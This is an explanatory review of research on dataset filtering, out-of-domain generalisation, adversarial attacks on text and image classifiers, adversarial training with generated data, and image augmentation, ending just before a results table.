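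Gokhale and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which probably explains much of this, because no straight line can separate an inner group of points from a circle around it. Suppose the inner points reach half a unit from the centre and the outer ones lie one unit away. A line that just touches the inner group cuts off a third of the outer circle, so it classifies all the inner points and a third of the outer points correctly. Its accuracy is 67% if the labels are equally common.

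The clusters happen to push the classifier towards such a line, because they add points with label 1 on the left and points with label 0 on the right. Without them, a linear classifier has little left to learn. On the rings that Le Bras and colleagues generated, filtering similarly hurt a linear classifier more than one that could draw curved boundaries. The toy result is therefore weak evidence that removing shortcuts is harmful in general, but it does show that a model too simple for the real rule can perform worse without the shortcut.

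### Accuracy on new domains

The table gives in-domain accuracy and average out-of-domain accuracy in percent. For question answering, accuracy means exact matches.

| Change to the source data | Inference, in | Inference, out | Questions, in | Questions, out | Digits, in | Digits, out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6 | 61.74 | 63.76 | 32.91 | 98.40 | 45.96 |
| Additional data | 87.8 | 63.30 | 65.07 | 42.69 | 98.54 | 47.36 |
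| Augmentation | 87.2 | 63.14 | 63.84 | 32.35 | 99.30 | 53.15 |
| Debiasing | 81.8 | 63.37 | 64.58 | 34.34 | 98.86 | 68.66 |
| Filtering | 62.6 | 65.75 | 49.56 | 21.38 | 95.27 | 33.65 |

Filtering lowered accuracy on all nine out-of-domain tests for question answering and digit recognition. On DROP, accuracy more than halved, from 20.09% to 9.25%. Out-of-domain accuracy also fell relative to in-domain accuracy. The ratio between them dropped from 52% to 43% on question answering and from 47% to 35% on digit recognition.

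On inference, between 90% and 100% of each strategy's overall gain comes from HANS, which supplies three of the ten scores in the average. Without those three, the baseline averages 68.4%, and none of the four strategies changes that by more than 0.2 points. The baseline's HANS scores equal those of Le Bras and colleagues, who left out the entailment half of the dataset, so the gains could again come partly from models predicting entailment less often.

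The gains from additional data, augmentation and debiasing on inference are also small compared with the variation between training runs. For example, additional data raised accuracy on the constituent cases in HANS by 5 points, from 21.7% to 26.7%, but Le Bras and colleagues found a standard deviation of 7.1 points between runs for a model trained on all of SNLI. Gokhale and colleagues give no standard deviations.

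### When more data helped

Additional data helped most on question answering, where adding five datasets to Natural Questions raised accuracy on every out-of-domain test, by 6.8 points on DROP and by 11.9 on TextbookQA. In-domain accuracy also rose, by 1.3 points. This is strong evidence that the combined data were better than Natural Questions alone, but the improvement could have come from the variety of the new data or from their quantity. Training a model on a mixture of all six datasets, cut to the size of Natural Questions, would have helped to separate the two effects.

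Gokhale and colleagues report that more data improves out-of-domain accuracy, except when augmentation is used for question answering. EDA lowered average accuracy on that task by 0.56 points and raised it on only one of the six tests, RACE. Gokhale and colleagues point out that Longpre and colleagues found no significant effect in 2019 when they augmented questions by translating them into another language and back.

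Adding USPS, a set of scanned digits from American mail, to the MNIST images also helped little. It raised average accuracy by 1.4 points but left accuracy on SVHN almost unchanged, at 33.87% compared with 33.85%. USPS digits are greyscale and handwritten, like those in MNIST, so a network learns little from them about coloured backgrounds or printed house numbers. In language inference, additional data and augmentation both slightly lowered accuracy on the distraction and noise tests.

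RandConv added no outside images and did far better, gaining 22.7 points. It raised accuracy on MNIST-M from 58.09% to 87.67% and on SVHN from 33.85% to 54.95%. MNIST-M differs from MNIST mainly in colour and texture, which RandConv scrambles. Its success seems to come from a good guess about how the new domains would differ, and it might help much less if they differed in digit shape.

### Two ways of attacking text

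For each text task, Gokhale and colleagues ran one search-based attack and applied six fixed kinds of edit.

For language inference, the search used BAE, which hides or inserts a word and has BERT propose words that fit the context. For question answering, it used Morpheus, which changes the inflection of words in the question, such as "opens" to "opened". The score for both is the number of queries needed.

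The six kinds of fixed edit are swapping characters, applying EDA, replacing words with neighbours in a space of word meanings, replacing words with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, making simple changes from the CheckList test suite (such as replacing a name or expanding a contraction), and rewriting small parts of the sentence with a language model (CLARE). The score is accuracy on the edited inputs, averaged over the six kinds.

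| Change to the source data | Inference, edited (%) | Inference, queries | Questions, edited (%) | Questions, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.65 | 53.56 | 59.54 | 19.55 |
| Additional data | 80.00 | 54.44 | 60.98 | 21.97 |
| Augmentation | 79.97 | 55.06 | 60.50 | 21.91 |
| Debiasing | 80.07 | 54.82 | 60.58 | 20.40 |
| Filtering | 64.25 | 51.13 | 47.38 | 19.19 |

The first three strategies barely changed accuracy on edited inputs. On question answering, additional data raised it by 1.44 points, but in-domain accuracy also rose by 1.31, so nearly all of the gain could come from the model being slightly better at the task. The same is true of debiasing, which raised accuracy by 1.04 points on edited inputs and 0.82 in-domain.

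Augmentation, by contrast, raised in-domain accuracy by only 0.08 points but accuracy on edited questions by 0.96 points. However, one of the six edits used in the test is EDA, which also produced the extra training data, and another uses WordNet, where EDA gets its synonyms. These two edits contributed about two-thirds of the gain. On inference, augmentation raised accuracy on both and on CLARE, but lowered it on the other three. With swapped characters, for example, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 77.7%. The gains therefore partly reflect training on the same kinds of edits used in the test.

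The query counts independently support a modest benefit on question answering. Morpheus needed 12% more queries after augmentation with EDA, although EDA doesn't specifically target changes of inflection. It also needed 12% more after other datasets were added.

### Did filtering make the models more fragile?

On question answering, filtering cut accuracy on edited inputs from 59.54% to 47.38%, and it fell for all six kinds of edit. But in-domain accuracy fell by even more, from 63.76% to 49.56%. Dividing one accuracy by the other allows for this:

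$$\frac{59.54}{63.76}\approx 0.93 \quad\text{(baseline)}, \qquad \frac{47.38}{49.56}\approx 0.96 \quad\text{(filtering)}.$$

The baseline lost about 7% of its accuracy when the questions were edited, and the model trained on filtered data lost about 4%. The models trained with additional data, augmentation or debiasing lost between these two amounts. By this measure, filtering made the model worse at answering questions but not more sensitive to edits.

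The ratio isn't a perfect measure of sensitivity. Edits can occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one. A weaker model may also get mainly the easiest questions right, and those answers may be more likely to stay right after editing. And a model that ignored the question would have a ratio of exactly 1, because only the question is edited. The higher ratio after filtering could therefore mean that the model relies less on the question's wording, which would hardly be an improvement. Training on a random subset of equal size would have shown how much the smaller training set explains both numbers, but Gokhale and colleagues did this only for digits.

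Query counts are less affected by in-domain accuracy, because attack software normally skips inputs that the model already gets wrong. After filtering, BAE needed 4.5% fewer queries on inference and Morpheus 1.8% fewer on question answering, which suggests that filtering made the models slightly more fragile. The real difference on inference may be a little larger, because BAE first tests the importance of every word, and that part of the count depends on sentence length. Even so, the effect is much smaller than the falls of 12 and 15 points in accuracy on edited text suggest.

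### Where the inference figures come from

A more basic problem is that the out-of-domain scores in the inference row for filtering seem to come from a different model than the one described. Gokhale and colleagues say they used AFLite to remove 90% of SNLI, which would leave about 55,000 pairs, and tested the resulting model on the SNLI test set. But nine of the ten out-of-domain scores are identical, to a tenth of a point, to those that Le Bras and colleagues published in 2020 for a model trained on 182,000 filtered pairs. The tenth, on predicate-argument structure, is 68.9% instead of 69.9%, which looks like a copying error. All ten baseline scores also match the 2020 results for the full data.

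Both papers give 38.5% for the filtered model on the constituent cases in HANS. Its accuracy varied widely between runs in 2020, so separate training runs could not plausibly agree so closely.

The in-domain figure appears to come from a third model. It equals the 62.6% that Le Bras and colleagues reported for their stricter 92,000-pair benchmark. That result isn't an in-domain accuracy, because AFLite had filtered the test questions too. Gokhale and colleagues say their setting is based on the earlier experiments, but they don't mark any figures as taken from them.

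The scores on edited sentences support the same conclusion. CheckList's edits are so mild that they lowered the baseline's accuracy by only 0.2 points, from 89.6% to 89.4%. The model trained on filtered data scored 72.3% on the edited sentences, almost ten points above its reported accuracy on the originals. Replacing names and expanding contractions can hardly make inference that much easier, so the model that Gokhale and colleagues attacked probably had an in-domain accuracy above 70%.

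CheckList accuracy can serve as a rough substitute for the missing figure. On the other five kinds of edit, the baseline averaged 77.7% and the filtered model 62.6%, in each case 0.87 of the model's CheckList accuracy. As with question answering, the filtered model's lower accuracy on edited sentences probably reflects worse performance on the task overall, with about the same sensitivity to edits as the baseline.

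Debiasing has a similar mismatch, with 89.2% on CheckList's edits and 81.8% on the originals. Additional data has a smaller one, with 89.2% and 87.8%. Gokhale and colleagues concluded that all four strategies lower in-domain accuracy on language inference, and inferred that SNLI differs greatly from the out-of-domain tests. However, the in-domain losses for debiasing and additional data may not be real.

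The mismatch weakens the comparison. The four-point gain out of domain is the AFLite result itself, so it doesn't independently confirm that result. The gain also came from a filter that kept a third of the data, whereas the filter for question answering kept a tenth, so the harsher filtering could explain part of the difference between the tasks. Gokhale and colleagues write that AFLite can improve out-of-domain accuracy on inference even with 10% of the data, but their figures don't test this.

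No single inference model here did better on new domains and worse under attack, and the two sets of scores seem to come from different models. Showing that filtering improves out-of-domain accuracy at the expense of adversarial robustness on inference would require testing both on the same model.

### Attacks and equal-size subsets on digits

The digit results don't have that problem, and they include the comparison missing from the other two tasks. Gokhale and colleagues attacked each network in ten ways, using $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ versions of FGSM, PGD, DeepFool (which looks for a small change that crosses the decision boundary), random uniform noise, and an older iterative method much like PGD. They measured accuracy at 20 perturbation limits between 0 and 2 and averaged it over the resulting curve.

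The network trained on filtered images did worse than the baseline under all ten attacks. Its in-domain accuracy was only 3.1 points lower (95.27% compared with 98.40%), so a general loss of accuracy can explain less of the damage here than on question answering. This is the study's best evidence that filtering reduces resistance to attack. But the filtered network was trained on only a tenth as many images, and the comparison with the full data can't separate the effect of using fewer images from the effect of how they were selected.

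The averages are harder to interpret for the $\ell_\infty$ attacks because they cover limits from 0 to 2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. Three-quarters of the range lies above 0.5, so the averages give most of their weight to limits at which robustness is impossible, and little to the small changes where networks can differ.

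M-ADA resisted attacks best, which is unsurprising because it trains on changes that raise the loss. Adding the USPS images did not improve robustness, contrary to the paper's general conclusion that more data helps both under attack and on new domains. Gokhale and colleagues are inconsistent about RandConv. They describe it as better than the baseline in their results, but their later summary lists debiasing as improving robustness only on the two text tasks.

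To separate the effect of the number of images from the effect of which images were chosen, they trained networks on 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the 10,000 MNIST images, selected either at random or by AFLite. Out-of-domain accuracy rose with the number of images and was higher for the random subsets than for the filtered ones. So AFLite reduces accuracy on digits partly by leaving less data and partly by selecting images that are worse for generalisation than random ones.

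This is the opposite of the SNLI result. The scores that Le Bras and colleagues reported for 182,000 random pairs average about 56% across the ten tests, compared with 66% for the same number of filtered pairs. It also differs from their ImageNet-A result, where filtering was slightly better than random selection.

Gokhale and colleagues used the same networks to test whether accuracy on new domains and accuracy under attack rise together. For each attack, they computed the Pearson correlation between the two across training sizes, which is 1 if they rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. All the correlations were positive. They were higher for random subsets under $\ell_2$ attacks and for filtered subsets under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

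The size of the training set alone could produce these correlations, because a network trained on 1,000 images is worse at almost everything than one trained on 10,000. The correlations therefore don't show that improving one kind of robustness improves the other. When the method changed instead of the size, the two measures often didn't improve together. RandConv was 15.5 points better than M-ADA on new domains, but M-ADA was better under attack. USPS images helped slightly on new domains but not under attack. EDA lowered out-of-domain accuracy on question answering and slightly raised accuracy on edited questions.

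### How far the results extend

Each strategy is represented by a single method on each task, and the methods for the same strategy sometimes have little in common. "Augmentation" means a form of adversarial training on digits and random edits on text. "Debiasing" means random textures on digits and reduced learning from examples with known shortcuts on text. The 22.7-point gain from debiasing on digits comes from RandConv and the 1.4-point gain on question answering comes from Mb-CR, so neither can be assumed to be typical of debiasing.

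The study also has no standard adversarially trained model for comparison. M-ADA comes closest, but Gokhale and colleagues ran it only on digits, and it is meant to prepare a network for new domains. Without such a baseline, it is hard to judge how the changes in robustness compare with what a purpose-built defence would achieve. The models were modest even for 2022. BERT and RoBERTa were no longer new, and DigitNet is a small network for a simple task.

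Nobody seems to have repeated the three-task comparison since 2025, with these models or newer ones. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) tests filters only in-domain, but still predicts that selecting difficult examples would work better out of domain, because easy examples contain more shortcuts. Its example is again negation in natural language inference. The results on question answering and digits give reason to doubt that this prediction holds for every task.

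Training can also emphasize hard examples without deleting the easy ones. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) describes earlier methods that train on all the examples, then run a second round that gives more weight to those the model got wrong, or uses only those. The model still sees the easy examples in the first round, which may avoid some of the losses that Gokhale and colleagues found.

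Recent work on mathematical and step-by-step reasoning gives conflicting results. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on problems of different difficulty, then tested it on 15 harder questions from a mathematics competition. Training on easy or random problems left accuracy at the original 33.3%, training on medium problems lowered it, and training on the hardest problems raised it to 40%. That gain is one question out of 15, so it is very weak evidence.

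*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports the opposite result, based on a more careful comparison. In one experiment, one model was trained on problems of complexity 10, 13, 17 and 20, and another on problems of complexity 17, 18, 19 and 20. Both had the same amount of training, number of complexity levels and share of the hardest problems. The model whose training included simpler problems was substantially more accurate at complexity 20.

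## Extra real and generated images for adversarial training

In the digit experiments by Gokhale and colleagues, adding USPS images did not make a network with ordinary training more resistant to attack. Extra images help much more in adversarial training. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 46% in 2017 to about 74% in 2024, and much of the rise came from training on more images, most of them generated.

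### Why robust accuracy needs more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) investigated why an adversarially trained network could classify almost all of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test images correctly. The network could fit the attacked training images but generalised poorly from them, and Schmidt and colleagues suspected that 50,000 training images were too few.

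They showed that this can happen even in a very simple problem. Each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has $d$ features with Gaussian noise around a class mean:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta^*, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2=\sqrt d, \qquad \sigma \le c\,d^{1/4}.$$

The classifier flips the sign of the training examples from the negative class, then uses the average of all the examples as its weights: $\hat w = \frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$. With a suitable constant $c$, one example is enough for an error of at most 1%. For the same error under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\epsilon$, a constant multiple of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples is enough. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that when $\sigma$ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$, no learning method can do much better than guessing under this attack with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples.

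To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of 1 in the positive class and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier trained on one example has weights of 1 plus the same amount of noise. For a new positive example, the noise in the weights and the noise in the example mostly cancel. The weighted sum therefore averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

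An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.25 avoids this cancellation. The attack moves the sum by 0.25 times the total size of the weights. Noise makes the average weight about 4.1 in size, so the sum moves by about 10,200, enough to cut accuracy to roughly 50%. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights. The attack then moves the sum by only 5,400, and accuracy under attack is back above 99.9%.

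The number of examples needed under attack grows with the square root of the dimension, so a problem with 100 times as many features needs ten times as many examples. But the gap also depends on the data. In a second model that Schmidt and colleagues studied, every feature is $+1$ or $-1$, so a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of these values undoes any small perturbation and needs no more examples than it would without an attack. MNIST images are almost purely black and white, which may be why networks had already reached about 90% robust accuracy on them.

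### Half a million unlabelled photographs

Labelled images are expensive, but Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) argued in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that most of the extra images don't need human labels. This is because a robust network gives the same prediction everywhere near an image, and checking that doesn't require a label.

Robust self-training trains an ordinary network on the labelled images, uses it to predict a label for each unlabelled image, and then adversarially trains a second network on both sets. On CIFAR-10, the first network was 96.0% accurate, so most of its predicted labels were probably right.

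For the last step they used a loss based on TRADES, a method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Zhang and colleagues split the error under attack into two parts: the ordinary error, and the extra error on images that the network classifies correctly until someone perturbs them. The loss has a term for each:

$$L(x,y) = -\log p_\theta(y\mid x) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big).$$

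The first term rewards the right label on the original image. The second, which doesn't use the label, penalises any change in the predicted probabilities under attack. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two.

The unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of thumbnails from search engines that also contains the CIFAR-10 images. Most of the collection shows none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with eleven outputs, one for each class and one for everything else. They removed near-copies of the CIFAR-10 test images, which left about 66 million candidates. For each class, they then kept the 50,000 images that the classifier assigned to it most confidently, 500,000 in total.

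With these images, accuracy under a tuned PGD attack was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES alone, and in-domain accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 84.9%. Ordinary training on the same extra images gave 96.4% in-domain accuracy but 0% under attack, so the images improve robustness only in combination with adversarial training. Stronger augmentation was not an adequate substitute for the extra images. In a weaker baseline with 47.5% robust accuracy, Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, gave 51.2%, and AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of transformations, gave 47.4%.

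In an experiment on SVHN, the dataset of house-number photographs, extra images improved robust accuracy almost as much with predicted labels as with true ones. Adversarial training on 73,000 labelled images gave 75.3% robust accuracy at a limit of 4/255. Adding 531,000 images with predicted labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding the same images with true labels raised it to 86.4%.

### A filter that keeps the easy images

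Carmon and colleagues filtered Tiny Images by keeping the images their classifier was surest about, whereas AFLite removes the examples that its classifiers predict most easily.

Carmon and colleagues tested how much their selection mattered by replacing some or all of the 500,000 selected images with random ones from the pool. They used a smaller network, whose robust accuracy was 52.1% without extra data. Random images alone gave a negligible gain. The gain was noticeable when half the images were selected ones, and close to the full gain when 80% were. Even the full selected set contained errors, including many images labeled "frog" or "deer" that showed neither animal, and they estimated that 90–95% of the set was relevant.

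This shows that extra images should be relevant to the task. It doesn't show that easy images of frogs are better than hard ones, because most of the random images weren't of any of the ten classes. The problem is different for AFLite, which starts from a dataset in which nearly every example is relevant. The SVHN result is closer to a test of easy examples. The 531,000 extra images are easier than the core set, and adding them still raised robust accuracy by more than ten points, but Carmon and colleagues didn't compare them with an equal number of hard images.

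Each added image also helped less as the set grew. A random 100,000 of the selected images gave about half the gain of all 500,000. Carmon and colleagues thought the benefit levelled off at around 500,000 images with their network and training budget, though they hadn't tuned the training for each amount. Adding more from the pool would also have meant including less relevant images.

### Images from a generator

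A generator can make as many relevant images as the available compute allows. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared samples from three generators. One of them, DDPM, is a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Only DDPM's samples prevented robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls late in training. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used DDPM images with predicted labels and reached 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 8.96 points above the previous best without outside data.

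The generated images produced that gain even though the generator had learned only from CIFAR-10's own training images. The theory and the SVHN result both suggest that adversarial training mainly needs more inputs, and a good generator supplies plausible new ones on which the network can learn to make stable predictions. According to the 2021 paper, DDPM's samples also covered the real distribution best among the four generators tested.

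*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) switched to a newer diffusion model, EDM, and used up to 50 million generated images. Its best network reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. When it used only a million images, it chose them from five million with a classifier. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that these were the 20% classified most confidently, so this filter also kept the easy images. *Raising the Bar* drew its own million at random to avoid a possible bias from the classifier.

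### How far more data can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether enough data and compute would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality, measured by FID, a distance between generated and real images that is lower for better generators. One of their formulas predicts the loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of images $D$:

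$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'.$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the last is a floor that neither can lower. Both $B'$ and $E'$ depend on FID, so better images lower the floor and make each added image more useful.

Image quality also affects how best to use more compute. With ten times the compute, the best choice for the worst generator was a network about 5.4 times as large and a dataset only 1.9 times as large. For one of the best generators, it was a network about 3.6 times as large and a dataset about 2.7 times as large. The network and the dataset should therefore grow at roughly similar rates when image quality is high. Earlier work had used networks that were too large for their data. With the same compute as the 70.69% network, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59%.

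The best network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% in-domain. It trained on 500 million samples, including 300 million different generated images, and training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues also put human-level accuracy at about 90%, and estimate that reaching it would take around $10^{30}$ operations, up to a billion times as many as their best network used. This estimate is a very long extrapolation and assumes that training methods and architectures stay the same.

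Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy using the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the best network. Three team members labelled these images and got about 64% right on average. Assuming people would label all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. The researchers also judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because the attack had hidden the object or made it look like something else. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%.

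However, invalid images probably don't explain the whole human shortfall. The three labellers did about 25% better on the same images before the attack, but still made a few hundred errors. Three or four points of the ten-point shortfall may come from images that were hard to recognise even before the attack. The labellers are also a small and unusual sample, since all three were from the research team.

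### Results from 2025 and 2026

The 73.71% was a record in 2024 and may have been beaten since. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still cited the plateau near 90% and reported that low-quality generated images limit the benefit of scale.

ImageNet is harder than CIFAR-10, and its standard attack limit is 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR-10. *Generalist++* (2025) notes that the computation required for adversarial training has limited work at this scale, and it cut its training attack from ten PGD steps to three. Its method raised a ResNet-50's in-domain accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.92 points. The strongest ImageNet networks are much larger than a ResNet-50. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used the 24 highest-ranked models on the RobustBench leaderboard in February 2025.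 Seven of them were versions of two large architectures, ConvNeXt and Swin, or were built on those versions.

The CIFAR-10 results above were all measured on CIFAR-10's own test set, so they don't show whether extra data also helps adversarially trained networks on new domains.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Even the best of these networks is less accurate in-domain than an ordinary one. One of the two main explanations is that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the data, so no amount of training data would remove it.

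*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the $d$ weak features is Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $y$ is the label and $\eta$ is tiny. If $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03, a single weak feature is nearly useless. But their average has a mean of 0.03 in the positive class and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

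An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06 moves that average from 0.03 to $-0.03$, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature gets 95% with or without the attack. Robustness therefore lowers in-domain accuracy by about five points.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces this choice. If in-domain accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, robust accuracy is at most

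$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta = 19\,\delta \quad\text{for } p=0.95.$$

A classifier with 99% in-domain accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy. This is because an attacked positive example looks exactly like an ordinary negative one whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier must give both the same label. Such negatives are rare, but a very accurate classifier must label most of them correctly, and it then mislabels the attacked positives.

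It is unclear how well this describes photographs. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that an accurate and robust classifier must exist, because people can classify images accurately and hardly notice the perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks also use fragile features that people ignore.

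The two papers also report different trends as the number of training images grows. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced in-domain accuracy by less when there were more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues found that it could raise in-domain accuracy when there were few images, especially on MNIST, and lower it when there were many. Both findings could be right if the reduction first grows and then shrinks as images are added. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which this happens for small perturbations.

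### How a correctly labelled example can raise the error

The second explanation is that the conflict comes from having too little data. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrated it with a curve-fitting problem from their earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019).

The true function is a staircase that rounds its input down, so both 4 and 4.5 have the value 4. Nearly all test inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9. The training inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with the correct values. The learner fits the smoothest curve through these points (the one with the smallest total squared second derivative), which is a straight line. The line is wrong by 0.5 at inputs such as 4.5, but it gives the right value at every whole number, including 5 to 9, which were not in the training data.

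Adding one augmented example, the input 4.5 with its correct value of 4, makes the curve bend downward, because it must rise to 4 at the input 4 and return to 4 at 4.5. Beyond 4.5 it continues as a straight line with a slope of about $-0.18$, so at the input 9 it gives about 3.2 instead of 9. The new example fixes an error of 0.5 at a rare input but causes errors of up to 5.8 at common ones.

The augmented example's label is correct, and the class of curves still includes one that passes through every step of the staircase. The example does harm because training favors smooth curves, which determines the curve's shape where there are no data. If the training set had included all the whole numbers up to 9, the same example would have done little damage.

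For example, suppose the true weights are 1 and 0, and the training data don't constrain either, so a learner that picks the smallest weights that fit sets both to 0. Adding an augmented example then correctly constrains their sum to 1, and the learner sets both to 0.5. This brings the first weight closer to its true value but moves the second further from its true value. If the two features are uncorrelated with variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the squared error goes from $\lambda_1$ to $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/4$, so it rises whenever the second feature's variance is more than three times the first's.

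Unlabelled data can fix this. In the staircase problem, the straight line from ordinary training correctly predicts 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 for the unlabelled inputs from 5 to 9. Robust self-training keeps the new curve close to these predictions while requiring equal values at 5 and 5.5, at 6 and 6.5, and so on. This produces the staircase, which is accurate at both kinds of input.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression this method never has a higher in-domain error than ordinary training, and that its error under attack is no higher than its in-domain error. The proof assumes noiseless labels and unlimited unlabelled data. CIFAR-10 has neither, and there the method recovered only part of the in-domain accuracy lost in adversarial training. Adding the 500,000 Tiny Images to adversarial training with PGD raised robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5% and in-domain accuracy from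 87.3% to 91.8%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training.

The conflict between robustness and in-domain accuracy also depends on the attack. When the attacker could rotate and shift the images instead of changing their pixel values, training on the worst of ten random transformations raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%. In-domain accuracy rose slightly too, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Adding the unlabelled images raised both further, to 75.1% and 95.8%.

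The trade-off for changes to pixel values was still an open problem in 2026. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, traced part of it to the training images nearest the decision boundary, whose predicted class an attack can change with a perturbation less than a tenth of the usual limit. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and weakened the perturbations on those images only, robust accuracy hardly changed, and in-domain accuracy improved with a suitable perturbation strength. Weakening the perturbations on the other images instead badly reduced robust accuracy.

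In that experiment, the network gained most of its robustness from the easier images. AFLite scores images differently but would probably remove many of the same ones, so filtering out easy examples before adversarial training could well reduce robustness.

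## Image augmentation tested on corruptions, new domains and attacks

Adversarial training is slow and lowers in-domain accuracy, so a fast augmentation that protected networks as well would be very useful. Augmentation already makes networks much better at classifying blurred, noisy or foggy photographs. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) tested five methods on corrupted images, new domains and attacks. The best of them cut the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by two-thirds, but none gave any real protection against the standard attack.

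### How each method makes an image

Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, blended each training image with three altered copies of itself. Each copy goes through one to three random operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colour levels. If $c_i(x)$ is the $i$-th copy, the new image is

$$x_{\mathrm{new}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x),$$

where $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and the random weights $w_i$ add up to 1. With $m=0.6$ and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original contributes 60% of each pixel's value and the copies contribute 20%, 12% and 8%. Blending keeps the result recognisable, whereas a long chain of operations can ruin an image. AugMix also adds a term to the loss that penalises different predictions for the original and two augmented versions of it.

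RandAugment uses similar operations but doesn't blend the results with the original image. It picks operations at random and applies them all at one strength, which the researcher tunes.

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) mixes training images with pictures unrelated to the task. These pictures are 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are patterns that strongly activate particular units of a network. The method starts with a training image or an altered copy of it, then applies up to four rounds of mixing. Each round combines the result so far with one of these pictures or another altered copy, by addition or multiplication. The label stays the same.

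*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which passes an image through a network built to compress or enlarge pictures and makes random changes to that network, such as setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their sign. The output shows the same object with odd distortions. Style augmentation uses a network to repaint the image in a random artistic style, which changes colours and textures but mostly keeps shapes, much as RandConv did for digits.

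Mixup takes a weighted average of two training images and their labels. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". Mixup is the only one of the six methods that changes the label, and Yoo and Yoon left it out because their theory doesn't cover changes to labels.

### Corrupted images and new domains

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are copies of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression. They change the distribution of the images, so accuracy on them is a form of out-of-domain accuracy, but they are not chosen to fool a particular network. According to Hendrycks and colleagues' AugMix paper, error rises from 22% on the ordinary ImageNet test set to 64% on ImageNet-C. A fair test keeps the corruptions out of training, so AugMix excludes operations such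 as changing contrast and brightness.

PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes, such as dogs and elephants. Researchers usually train on three of these domains and test on the fourth. OfficeHome has the same structure, but its classes are everyday objects.

The table gives Yoo and Yoon's results in percent. Lower is better for error, and higher is better for accuracy.

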